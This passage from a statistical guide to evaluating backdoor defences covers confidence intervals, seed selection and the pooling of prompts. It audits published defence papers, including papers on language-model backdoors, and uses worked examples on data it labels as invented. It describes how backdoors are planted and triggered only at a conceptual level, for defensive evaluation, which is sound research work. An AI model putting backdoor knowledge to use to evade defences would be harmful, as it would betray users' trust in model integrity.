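where σ²ᵥ is the variance between victims and σ²_d the variance between defence runs on the same victim, including prompt noise. For a fixed budget, the most efficient choice is

k = √[(cost of an installation without the defence / cost of a defence run) × (σ²_d/σ²ᵥ)]

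If training the victim and twin takes 40 times as much compute as running the defence, and the variance between defence runs is a tenth of the variance between victims, the best k is 2. Beyond that, training another victim is better than running the defence again. A defence whose results vary as much as Neural Cleanse's justifies a larger k, but no number of defence runs reduces the first term, σ²ᵥ/S.

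Sometimes the budget covers only one installation, for instance with a very large language model. The experimenter can then measure that victim thoroughly, with many prompts and several defence runs, and limit the claim to that victim. Repeating the experiment on a smaller model gives some idea of how much installations vary, although the larger model may vary more or less. One well-measured failure is still enough to refute a claim that a defence always removes a certain backdoor.

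### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

Selecting seeds by their results can change a conclusion more than any choice of formula. In the invented data, the mean drop is 34.2 points, but the three best seeds average 45.7. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five seeds is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 22 points in this data. The best of ten is about 1.5 above, so trying more seeds and reporting the best exaggerates the drop further.

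The simplest protection is to name the seeds in advance and report all of them. Tamang used seeds 0 to 4 throughout. With 10% of the X-ray data poisoned, one of the five models had an accuracy of 46.8%, below the 64.2% it would have scored by always answering "pneumonia". Training may have failed, but Tamang had no direct evidence of that and kept the run. The mean across all five seeds is 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and the mean without that run is 82.8%. Reporting both means, as Tamang does, shows readers how much one run affects the result.

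Similar selection can happen within a run. For some experiments, Clarke and colleagues report the highest rate each run reached during training instead of the final rate, and they mark these cases. A peak shows that a behaviour can appear at all, but it overstates how often the finished model shows it. If a paper used peak rates for the poisoned baseline and final rates for the defended model, the defence would look better than it is.

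Some analysis decisions can't be made before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues list six that they made afterwards. They made one of these, an exclusion involving the defence SAU, after they knew its outcome. Readers can discount a disclosed decision like this or ask for the result without the exclusion.

Adding seeds until the average looks good is also a form of selection, because a lucky early streak ends the experiment while an unlucky one leads to more runs. In the invented data, someone who stopped after seeds 1 and 2 would have reported a mean drop of 43 points and missed the installation in which the backdoor failed to take hold. Setting the number of seeds in advance avoids this. If that is impractical, the experimenter can continue until the interval reaches a chosen width, which does not favour high averages over low ones. This rule needs a minimum number of seeds, because two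 or three can agree closely by chance.

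## Computing the interval

An interval computed from test prompts supports a claim about one finished model, but a claim about how a defence performs in general needs an interval computed from backdoor installations.

### One model's rate

The textbook interval for a rate is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable when a defence works well. For example, if a defended model refuses none of 200 triggered prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

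The exact binomial interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, avoids this. It keeps every true rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one with a probability of 2.5% or more. For 0 refusals in 200, the upper limit p solves

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.025

which gives 1.8%. A model with a measured ASR of zero could therefore still obey the trigger about once in 55 prompts.

The Wilson interval keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but computes the standard error from the candidate rate and not from the observed rate. With r for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, its limits are

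[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

In seed 1 of the invented data, the defended model refused 28 of 200 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 9.9% to 19.5%. A count of 0 out of 200 gives an interval of 0% to 1.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared these methods on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage was close to its nominal level even with few questions, while the exact interval tended to be wider than necessary. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. All these methods assume that the prompts are independent draws, so they don't suit a set of 200 prompts made by rewording 20 requests.

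The drop for a single victim needs one more ingredient, because the same prompts usually serve before and after the defence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to error bars for language-model tests, gives the formula

SE(drop) = √[SE(P)² + SE(D)² − 2 × correlation × SE(P) × SE(D)]

For seed 1, the 48-point drop has a margin of ±8.3 points if the two models' results on the same prompts are uncorrelated, and ±7.0 points if their correlation is 0.3. Both margins apply only to that victim model.

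### The drop over seeds

For the defence's average effect, the interval is the mean drop plus or minus a multiple of its standard error over seeds. The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that a few seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. With five seeds it is 2.776:

34.2 ± 2.776 × 8.42 = 10.8 to 57.6 points

The interval is wide, but it excludes zero, so the defence very probably lowers the ASR on average. Prompt noise needs no separate correction because each seed's drop already contains it.

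The t-interval is exact when the results are normally distributed. For skewed (lopsided) data, Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, cites a rule of thumb that a 95% interval needs at least (5.66 × skewness)² observations to keep its coverage at 94% or better. The five invented drops have a skewness of about −0.85, mainly because of seed 3, so the rule gives a minimum of 23 seeds. Five seeds give a very poor estimate of skewness, so 23 is only a rough guide, but the interval may well miss the true mean more often than one time in 20.

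### The error of pooling prompts

The five defended models refused 116 of 1,000 prompts in total. It is tempting to treat these as 1,000 independent observations, which gives a much narrower interval for the defended rate:

| Method (invented data) | 95% interval for the mean defended rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts treated as independent (Wilson) | 9.8% to 13.7% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 7.1% to 16.1% |
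| t-interval over five seeds | 4.5% to 18.7% |

The pooled interval is wrong for a claim about the defence because prompts given to the same model share that model's peculiarities. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. In the invented data, ρ is only about 0.026 for the defended rate, but with 200 prompts per model this multiplies the variance by about six. The 1,000 prompts therefore give roughly the same precision as 160 independent ones.

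For this problem, Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. That test had hundreds of passages, but with five seeds the method still gives too narrow an interval (second row of the table), because it slightly underestimates the spread and uses 1.96 where 2.776 is needed. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

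*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how badly pooling can fail. Its experiments used school maths problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 99% of the time. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the intervals were just as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

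Qiu restored most of the lost coverage, to between 93% and 98%, by estimating ρ from separate pilot data and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect. The same method might help someone who can run only two or three installations, if earlier runs of the same attack show how much installations vary.

When only the overall rate is available, a cautious substitute is to use the number of groups as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for rates based on 670 generated answers to 52 prompts, computing a Wilson interval as if there had been 52 observations. At a rate of 50%, the margin would be about 13 percentage points with a sample size of 52, instead of 4 with 670.

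### The mitigation percentage

An interval for the mitigation percentage is harder to compute because the percentage is a ratio whose denominator is also uncertain. The most obvious method is a t-interval on the five per-seed percentages. Their mean is 109.8% and their standard error is 22.8 points, so the interval runs from 46.6% to 172.9%. Most of that width comes from seed 3.

Franz calls this the index method and found it in almost all the example studies he collected. In his simulations, the coverage of its intervals was often much too low, and more data could lower it further. A larger sample narrows the interval around the mean of ratios, which may be biased.

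Fieller's method gives an interval for the ratio of means instead. The statistician E. C. Fieller developed it in papers from 1932 to 1954, and von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, restate it with a proof. The idea is to turn a question about a ratio into a question about an ordinary mean. If the true mitigation is m, then the average of

drop − m × gap

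over all installations is zero, where the gap is P − C. For any candidate m, the experimenter can compute this quantity in each seed and run a t-test of whether its mean is zero. The confidence set consists of every m that the test does not reject.

| Candidate m (invented data) | Mean of drop − m × gap | Standard error | Mean / standard error | Within ±2.776? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.95 | No |
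| 100% | −5.2 | 2.9 | −1.78 | Yes |
| 130% | −17.0 | 6.1 | −2.79 | No |

Nobody has to test candidates one at a time, because the limits solve a quadratic equation. Write a for the mean drop, g for the mean gap, V(a) and V(g) for the squared standard errors of these means, and V(a,g) for the covariance of the two means, which measures how far they move together. A candidate survives the test if

(a − mg)² ≤ t² [V(a) − 2mV(a,g) + m²V(g)]

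Collecting the powers of m gives

[g² − t²V(g)] m² − 2[ag − t²V(a,g)] m + [a² − t²V(a)] ≤ 0

For the invented data, a is 34.2, g is 39.4, V(a) is 70.8, V(g) is 121.2, V(a,g) is 91.7 and t² is 7.71. The inequality becomes

618.4m² − 1,280.7m + 623.6 ≤ 0

The condition holds between m = 0.783 and m = 1.289, so the 95% interval for the mitigation of 86.8% runs from 78% to 129%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the ratio would rise steeply if the true gap were smaller than the measured one. The data rule out a defence that removes only 70% of the backdoor's effect, but they cannot distinguish 80% removal from complete removal.

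Like the t-interval, the method is exact only if the average drop and average gap follow bell curves. Leaving out seed 3 under a rule set in advance gives an interval from 76% to 109%, which applies to installations where the backdoor took hold.

### When the interval excludes nothing

Suppose the experimenter had stopped after the first three seeds. The mean drop is 30.0 points and the mean gap 32.7, so the estimated mitigation is 91.8%. With three seeds, the t multiplier is 4.303, and the same calculation gives

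−3,680m² + 5,914m − 2,383 ≤ 0

This is true for every value of m. The 95% confidence set contains 0%, 100%, −500% and every other number.

The confidence set has to extend to infinity mainly because the true average gap might be close to zero. The estimated gap has a standard error of 16.0 points, so its own interval runs from −36 to 102 points, which includes zero.

The set excludes no value only if the data are compatible with the gap and the drop both being zero, so the evidence for the drop must be weak as well. That is the case here, because even the candidate nearest to rejection, m = 79%, has a mean only 3.59 standard errors from zero, below the cutoff of 4.303. If the evidence for the drop were stronger, Fieller's method would exclude a middle range and keep everything below and above it.

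A set like this correctly describes what the three runs show about the average over installations, even though it looks like a failure of the method. One of the three victims had almost no backdoor, so the size of the average backdoor effect is very uncertain, and the share removed is even more uncertain. The experimenter can still report each victim's results or run more installations.

Franz describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method which always gives finite limits for a ratio can have coverage far below its stated level. He also warns against reporting Fieller's interval only when it is finite, because the unlimited sets count among the 95% that contain the true value, and the coverage of those that remain can be much lower.

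### Resampling with the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. A two-level bootstrap imitates both sources of chance, the installations and the prompts:

1. Draw five seeds at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each drawn seed, draw 200 of its prompts with replacement, and use the same drawn prompts for the victim, the defended model and the twin.
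3. Compute the score from the redrawn results.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores (the percentile interval).

If every seed used the same 200 prompts, step 2 should draw one set of prompts and use it for all seeds. The bootstrap works for almost any score and doesn't require normally distributed data, but it assumes that the seeds that were run are representative of all the seeds that could have been run.

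That assumption is weak when there are few seeds. From n seeds, the number of different samples is the binomial coefficient "2n − 1 choose n", as *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) notes in a discussion of small samples in credit risk. Three seeds give only 10 samples and five give 126, so 10,000 repetitions keep drawing the same few combinations. Redrawing the prompts makes the results look smoother but adds no information about other installations.

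Bootstrap intervals from small samples are also too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bootstrap standard error of a mean is smaller than the usual one by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). This makes it 11% too small for five seeds and 18% too small for three. The percentile interval also lacks the larger t multiplier. For the invented drop, resampling the five seeds gives an interval of 18.0 to 47.2 points, compared with 10.8 to 57.6 for the t-interval. Resampling the prompts as well would widen the bootstrap interval by only about a point.

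If results are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, the bootstrap interval can cover that mean at most 93.75% of the time with five seeds, and at most 75% with three. The average of redrawn seeds can't lie outside the range of the original seeds, so the interval misses whenever all the original seeds fall on the same side of the true mean. With five seeds, this happens in 2 cases out of 32. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) likewise finds that no percentile interval has true 95% coverage for five normally distributed observations.

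For the mitigation percentage, the methods disagree sharply. The bootstrap row in this table comes from resampling whole seeds.

| 95% interval for mitigation (invented data) | All five seeds | First three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval on per-seed percentages | 46.6% to 172.9% | −30.8% to 284.6% |
| First-order formula for a ratio, with t multiplier | 74.8% to 98.8% | 69.0% to 114.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap of the ratio of means | 80.3% to 97.4% | 85.7% to 200% |
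| Fieller | 78.3% to 128.9% | Excludes no value |

With three seeds, the bootstrap interval runs from the lowest to the highest of its ten possible values. The upper limit is 200% because one sample in 27 consists of seed 3 three times. The lower limit of 85.7% is just the lowest mitigation among these three victims, so it isn't strong evidence that the defence works.

The bootstrap t, a more refined bootstrap, computes a t-value in each redrawn sample and uses the distribution of those values in place of Student's table. Owen found that it had good coverage in small samples but gave long and erratic intervals, while BCa, a popular corrected version of the percentile interval, often had coverage far below its target. With three seeds, one redrawn sample in nine contains the same seed three times and so has no spread, which can make the bootstrap t interval infinite.

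For ratios, Franz recommends Hwang's version of the bootstrap, which resamples Fieller's test statistic and so can also produce unbounded confidence sets. It works well when results clearly don't follow a normal distribution, but its coverage is slightly too low with fewer than about 15 observations.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) helped establish the habit of using bootstrap intervals with few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they urged researchers who train game-playing programs to report these intervals even with 3 to 10 runs. Their scores combined 26 games, and they redrew runs separately for each game, so three runs per game gave 10²⁶ possible samples, compared with 10 for a single game. Their intervals were still too narrow with three runs. An experiment with one attack and one type of victim has far fewer possible samples,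 and the t-interval is usually safer for its average drop.

### Hierarchical models and their priors

A hierarchical model describes the installations and the prompts together. Each seed has its own true rate, the true rates follow some distribution across installations, and the observed refusals in each seed vary around its true rate. Bowyer and colleagues provide such a model for grouped questions, and seeds can take the place of the groups. Their model has two unknowns, the average rate θ and a number d that is large when the groups resemble each other.

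The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each value before any data are seen. The program draws thousands of pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. The middle 95% of the weighted values of θ form the interval, which always lies between 0% and 100%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this was the only method with the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size, though the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumed.

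With few seeds, the prior matters a lot because the data provide little information about how much installations vary. We can see this in a simplified model that treats the five invented drops as draws from a normal distribution. The informative priors in the table carry as much weight as a standard deviation measured on eleven earlier seeds.

| Prior belief about the standard deviation between seeds | 95% interval for the mean drop (invented data) |
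|---|---|
| None | 10.8 to 57.6 points |
| About 10 points | 21.6 to 46.8 points |
| About 30 points | 8.0 to 60.4 points |

With the usual uninformative prior, the model reproduces the t-interval exactly. A prior that favours consistent results across seeds halves the width, but this is an improvement only if real experience supports that prior.

A prior copied from other software can also be unsuitable. The prior of Bowyer and colleagues has an average d of 1, which suits groups of questions that differ greatly in difficulty. The defended rates in the invented data correspond to a d of about 37, which has practically no probability under that prior. The prior implies far more variation between seeds than there is, so the interval would probably be too wide. Anyone who uses a hierarchical model should state the prior and show the result under at least one reasonable alternative.

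### A nested interval for a published defence

*Defusing the Trigger* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more thorough confidence intervals for a backdoor defence. Its method, TIARA, monitors a language model's attention (the weights that determine which words influence each other) as the model reads a prompt, and spreads it more evenly when it concentrates unusually strongly on a few words. Averaged over all tests, TIARA reduced the ASR from 96.9% to 11.5% (95% interval 9.9% to 13.2%).

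The tests covered 36 settings (three models, four attacks and three tasks), with five independent realisations of the attack for each pair of model and attack. The bootstrap redrew settings, realisations and prompts 10,000 times, so the interval reflects variation in all three. It applies to the defended ASR, not to the drop or to a mitigation percentage. Treating the 96.9% baseline as exact would give a relative reduction of 88.1%, with limits of 86.4% and 89.8%. This leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is probably small when almost every attack succeeds.

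The 36 settings combine only four attacks and three models, so they are not independent experiments. With TIARA, the average ASR per attack ranged from 8.2% to 16.0%. A t-interval that treats the four attack averages as the sample runs from 5.9% to 17.1%, more than three times as wide as the published interval. This calculation is rough because the four attacks are not a random sample of all possible attacks, but it is a better guide to the average ASR over other, similar attacks. The published interval describes performance on a mixture of settings much like the ones tested.

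### Comparing two defences

When two defences have run on the same victims, the experimenter can take the difference within each seed and compute an interval for its mean. Suppose that a second defence, also invented, leaves the five victims with these rates:

| Invented data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 14 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 11.6 | 4.5 to 18.7 |
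| Second defence | 11 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 9.0 | 3.8 to 14.2 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.7 to 4.5 |

The second defence did better on every victim, and the interval for the difference excludes zero, even though the separate intervals overlap almost completely. Most of the width of the separate intervals comes from differences between victims, which affect both defences and cancel out in the subtraction. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the defences are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about overlapping intervals and recommend computing an interval for the difference.

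Fieller's method also works for the difference in mitigation between the two defences, with the difference between their defended rates replacing the drop. The second defence has a mitigation of 93.4%, which is 6.6 points higher than the first, and the interval for this difference is 4.3 to 12.2 points.

In Fan and colleagues' main comparison, TIARA's average ASR was 7.2 percentage points lower than that of the best rival that also leaves the model's weights unchanged, with a paired interval from 5.4 to 9.1. Three defences that do change the weights had ASRs of 10.0%, 10.6% and 11.8%. All three rates lie inside TIARA's own interval, but this doesn't show that the four defences are equally effective. Estimating how much they might differ requires an interval for each paired difference.

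An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two defences are equal, because it may also include large differences. To claim that they are practically equal, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If differences below 5 points didn't matter, the two invented defences would count as practically equal, even though one is almost certainly a little better. Xu and colleagues follow a similar principle in their tests of accuracy loss, reporting an inconclusive result as an interval and never as proof that no accuracy was lost.

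Comparing many defences produces false findings by chance. Ten defences make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 intervals would still exclude zero on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of comparisons. If the invented comparison were one of three, its multiplier would rise from 2.776 to 3.96 and its interval would run from −0.1 to 5.3 points, which includes zero. With 45 comparisons and five seeds, the multiplier would be about 8.4, so only very consistent differences would have intervals that exclude zero.

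The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences, rather than the chance of any false finding. The choice can change the conclusions. When Xu and colleagues tested whether seven defences lower the accuracy of a clean model, the loss was significant for five under Bonferroni and for all seven under Benjamini–Hochberg.

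Some bootstrap methods adjust for all comparisons together and give narrower intervals than Bonferroni, but they need many groups. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) checked one such method with 40 groups and ten comparisons, and all the intervals were correct together only 90.6% to 93.5% of the time, below the 95% target. Bonferroni with t-intervals reached 96.4% to 97.6% but missed more real effects. Backdoor experiments rarely have even 40 installations, so Bonferroni is the safer choice for a few planned comparisons.

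## What audits found in published defence papers

It is hard to tell how often papers on backdoor defences repeat their experiments or report a confidence interval. Abad and colleagues read 183 of these papers and recorded many details of each evaluation, but not the number of runs. The details they recorded give some idea of how much of a published result a reader can check.

### The audit of 183 papers

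Abad and colleagues collected the defence papers published at nine leading conferences from 2018 to 2025, 48 from four security conferences and 133 from five AI conferences. They added two defences published elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because later papers often use them for comparison. The collection excludes papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had not yet taken place.

The auditors went through the papers by hand and recorded each one's datasets, networks, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics in a spreadsheet, along with what the defender must know or have. They don't report checking whether two readers would code a paper the same way. The lack of a reported check hardly matters for recording whether code is available, but it matters more for judging whether a paper "considers" an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it.

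| | AI conferences | Security conferences | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release source code | | | about 80% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Report ASR | 65% | 80% | 69% |
| Report clean accuracy | 48% | 39% | 46% |
| Report running time | | | about 5% |

The overall shares for ASR and clean accuracy are averages of the two groups, weighted by their number of papers.

Some defences only flag suspicious models or inputs, and papers on these reasonably report detection rates instead of ASR. The same applies to some of the papers that omit clean accuracy, but a paper on a method that alters a model should always report it. The audit doesn't split its counts by type of defence, so the number of repair papers that omit clean accuracy is unknown. Some counts may also be too low because papers use different names for the same metric.

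Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but in their conclusion they write that the same 73% were tested only on those two datasets. The first version is more likely to be right, because they also found that most papers use three datasets.

### The missing baseline

Abad and colleagues state that many papers omit the attack's success rate without a defence. A reader of such a paper has the rate with the defence (D) but not the rate without it (P), and so can't compute a percentage-point drop, a relative reduction or a floor-corrected mitigation, or check one that the paper prints. Abad and colleagues make this point in a single sentence and don't count the papers, but their spreadsheet has an entry for attack performance with and without the defence, so a count may be possible.

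Their own experiments show why the ASR without a defence matters. They ran five attacks on undefended models and averaged the results over poisoning rates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, BadNets reached an ASR of 97% to 99%, depending on the network, while WaNet reached only 34% to 48%. If a defended model ended at 40%, the defence would have removed more than half of the BadNets effect but little or none of WaNet's. The AdvDoor attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-100 but at most 0.07% of the time on ImageNet, where even a useless defence would leave an ASR of almost zero.

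Most of the 183 papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor, although the share that do has grown. This omission can hide a large loss of accuracy. Without poison or defence, the four networks in the experiments had an average clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-100. When a defence was applied, still with no poison in the data, the average fell to 71.6% with PDB, 68.3% with NAD, 39.6% with I-BAU and 3.6% with AIBD. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Nobody had tuned AIBD's defaults for CIFAR-100, but someone who downloaded the code and ran it would get much the same result.

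### No count of repeated runs

The spreadsheet has no entry for seeds, repeated runs, error bars or intervals. The audit therefore doesn't report what share of papers repeated their experiments, even though Abad and colleagues recommend repeating experiments in every evaluation.

They base this recommendation on one setting, BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100, which they ran ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half. They call the ten runs independent trials but do not say whether each one trained a new victim model. The 0.5% rate is also the lowest they tested, and the spread may well be smaller when the attack is stronger.

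They describe no repeats for the rest of their 2,798 completed runs. They report averages over networks, attacks or poisoning rates, which cancel some of the noise between runs. The broad patterns are therefore probably sound, such as the many defences that work on MNIST and fail on ImageNet, but a comparison of two defences in a single setting relies on one run of each.

They recommend the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, among other measures of spread. When a defence lowers the mean ASR close to zero, dividing by it inflates the coefficient. A defence that leaves an ASR of 1% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point has a coefficient of 100%. One that leaves an ASR of 90% with a standard deviation of 9 points has a coefficient of 10%, so it would look ten times as stable although it hardly works. Reporting the standard deviation in percentage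 points avoids this problem.

### Earlier warnings about how victims are trained

Criticism of these evaluations began soon after the first defences appeared. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) examined five defences and found at least one of three faults in each. The faults were testing only backdoors trained with a narrow range of settings, assuming that the trigger is small or always leads to the same class, and not trying an attacker who knows the defence. Garg was also criticising his own work, since he had co-written *BadNets* and the paper that introduced Fine-Pruning, one of the five defences.

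Fine-Pruning illustrates the complaint about training settings. It deletes neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. It had worked on a face-recognition model with a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses. When Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with other settings, the defence failed because ordinary faces also activated the backdoor's neurons.

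They then trained nine backdoored models and counted a defence as successful if the ASR ended below 20%. Fine-Pruning succeeded on one model and Neural Cleanse on three, two of them only because the experimenters gave it the target class. Their table includes the ASR before the defence, so readers can calculate the relative reduction even when a defence failed. Two of the failures differ widely: Neural Cleanse cut the ASR of a sunglasses backdoor from 99.98% to 38.09%, a relative reduction of 62%, while Fine-Pruning cut that of a backdoor with a two-part trigger from 99.90% to 99.62%, a reduction of 0.3%. Each entry is a single value, and the paper mentions no repeats.

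In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in methods for detecting backdoors in language models. Backdoors were harder to detect when training on the poisoned data had been either more or less intense than the default. They report this for 12 of 18 comparisons, all with one fairly small language model and two datasets. The study concerns detection, so it doesn't show that mitigation percentages shift in the same way, but Xu and colleagues' learning-rate experiments suggest that they can.

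Running more seeds doesn't solve this problem, because five seeds of the default recipe give a confidence interval only for that recipe, and a real attacker can use another. Testing a few different recipes, even with fewer seeds each, would give better evidence of whether a defence is reliable.

### Five papers from 2026

Recent papers differ widely in which parts of an experiment they repeat and in what their "±" means. The five below are examples rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how common any practice is.

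*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters suspicious image-text pairs out of training data. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to guess the trigger, then retrains the victim model on correctly labelled texts that contain the guess. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repairs networks that locate objects in photographs.

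The other two papers are less typical. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) compare a plain network with one whose output has to pass through fixed logical rules. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tune chat models on examples that mix a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and try to confine the unwanted trait to one prompt. The unwanted trait then behaves much like a backdoor, although nobody planted one.

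| Paper | What varied between runs | Repeats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, follow-up controls | Training seed | 3 | Standard deviation |
| Li and colleagues, tests with parts of the method removed | Nothing | 1 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, main comparison | Nothing shown | Single values | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, test of poisoning rates | Independent runs | 5 | Standard deviation |
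| Dunnett and colleagues | The defender's clean images | 5 | Medians in the text |
| Corallo and colleagues | Seed | 5 | Standard deviation |
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | Training seed | 3 | 95% bootstrap interval |

None of these spreads covers as many sources of variation as the interval for TIARA.

The standard deviations reported by Corallo and colleagues show that some attacks failed, which the means alone would not show. In one task, the model reads a handwritten digit and multiplies it by a given number from 0 to 9. With BadNets and a target answer of 13, the plain network had an ASR of 59.9% ± 48.9. Three seeds at 99.9% and two at zero would give these figures, so the backdoor probably worked in three of the five seeds. For two other target answers, the ASR was 80.1% ± 39.5, which fits four successes and one failure.

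With the logical rules, the ASR for the answer 13 was zero in every seed, because no two single digits multiply to 13. The average ASR fell by 59.9 points, but the rules presumably blocked the backdoor completely in the seeds that had one. The figures also fit only the version of the standard deviation that divides by the number of seeds. The usual sample version divides by one less and would give 54.7 points. With five seeds, the two versions always differ by about 11%, so a paper should name the one it uses.

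Zhang and colleagues report an average ASR reduction of 76.2% in their abstract, which does not match any of three reductions calculated from their main comparison table. Across the table's twelve combinations of attack and dataset, the average ASR is 93.29% before the defence and 14.29% after it. That is a drop of 79.0 points, or a relative reduction of 84.7%. Averaging the relative reductions for the twelve combinations gives 84.2%.

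The abstract also gives a lead of 13.7% over the next-best defence, MuScleLoRA. This is a difference in percentage points, calculated from a printed average of 27.98% for MuScleLoRA. MuScleLoRA's twelve rates in the table average 29.55%, so the lead should be 15.3 points. The ranking stays the same, and both errors make the new defence look slightly worse than it was.

The single values are a bigger limitation. On a set of news articles, MuScleLoRA left an ASR of 2% to 3% for two attacks and 97% to 100% for the other two. A single value can't show whether the defence always fails against those attacks or failed only in that run. The defence of Zhang and colleagues lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3% in one combination, far more than in any other. Their test of poisoning rates used five runs, which could help explain such cases, but the paper shows them only as points and error bars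 in a plot.

Li and colleagues used a single seed to test which parts of TraceGuard matter. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, the full method left an ASR of 3.2%, while a version that always removes 5% of the data left 84.6%. In a separate test with three seeds, the full method had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on this attack, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 81-point gap. They also conclude that TraceGuard stays within one point of an ideal filter that removes the same number of examples. One seed is too few to support that claim. If both filters vary by 1.9 points between seeds, single runs of two equally good filters would typically differ by 2.7 points.

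For another attack in the same test, the ASR was 31% with no filter, 59% when the filter removed a fixed 5% of the data, and 80% when the filter lacked two of its six measurements. Bad filtering may strengthen this attack, or an attack that succeeds about a third of the time may vary a lot between seeds. Removing 5% of the data can hardly raise the poison's share of what remains, which counts against the first explanation. But with only one seed per version, the results can't show which explanation is right.

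TraceGuard's main result also shows why it is useful to report the attack's success rate without the defence. After filtering, the rate was 1% or less in 13 of 19 configurations. In one configuration it had been 0.02% before filtering, and Li and colleagues rightly describe this as a control, not a success of the defence. In another, it rose from 4.4% to 6.8% after filtering, a relative reduction of −55%.

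Dunnett and colleagues varied which clean images the defender had. The spread in their results therefore shows how much the outcome depends on those images, and it grew as they cut the clean data from 5% of the training set to 1.25%. If they used the same victim models throughout, the spread doesn't show how much the result would change with a new victim model.

The paper's headline reductions of 83% and 94% are unusual because they are relative to the ASR under the best rival defence, rather than the ASR with no defence. On general photographs, the median ASR was 16.3% with the paper's defence and 94.5% with the best rival. On traffic signs, it was 3.7% and 65.3%. If the undefended ASR was close to 100%, the reductions relative to it would be about 84% and 96%, close to the published figures. But if a stronger rival had left an ASR of 20% on traffic signs, the same 3.7% would count as a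 reduction of only 81.5%.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues average over seeds before they rescale their scores against reference models, which gives a ratio of means. Their bootstrap intervals reflect variation between training seeds and between test samples. With only three seeds, the interval for a single pair of model and trait is unreliable. The main results average six pairs, and their interval is more reliable if the bootstrap redraws seeds separately for each pair. It still applies only to those six pairs.

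### Reasons for reporting so little

Computing time is the most obvious reason for not repeating runs, and a good one for a large benchmark. Abad and colleagues' completed experiments took more than 170 days of computing. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Running everything five times would have taken more than two years. Abad and colleagues instead repeated one setting ten times, which was a sensible compromise, though repeating a few more settings would have shown whether the spread in results depends on the attack.

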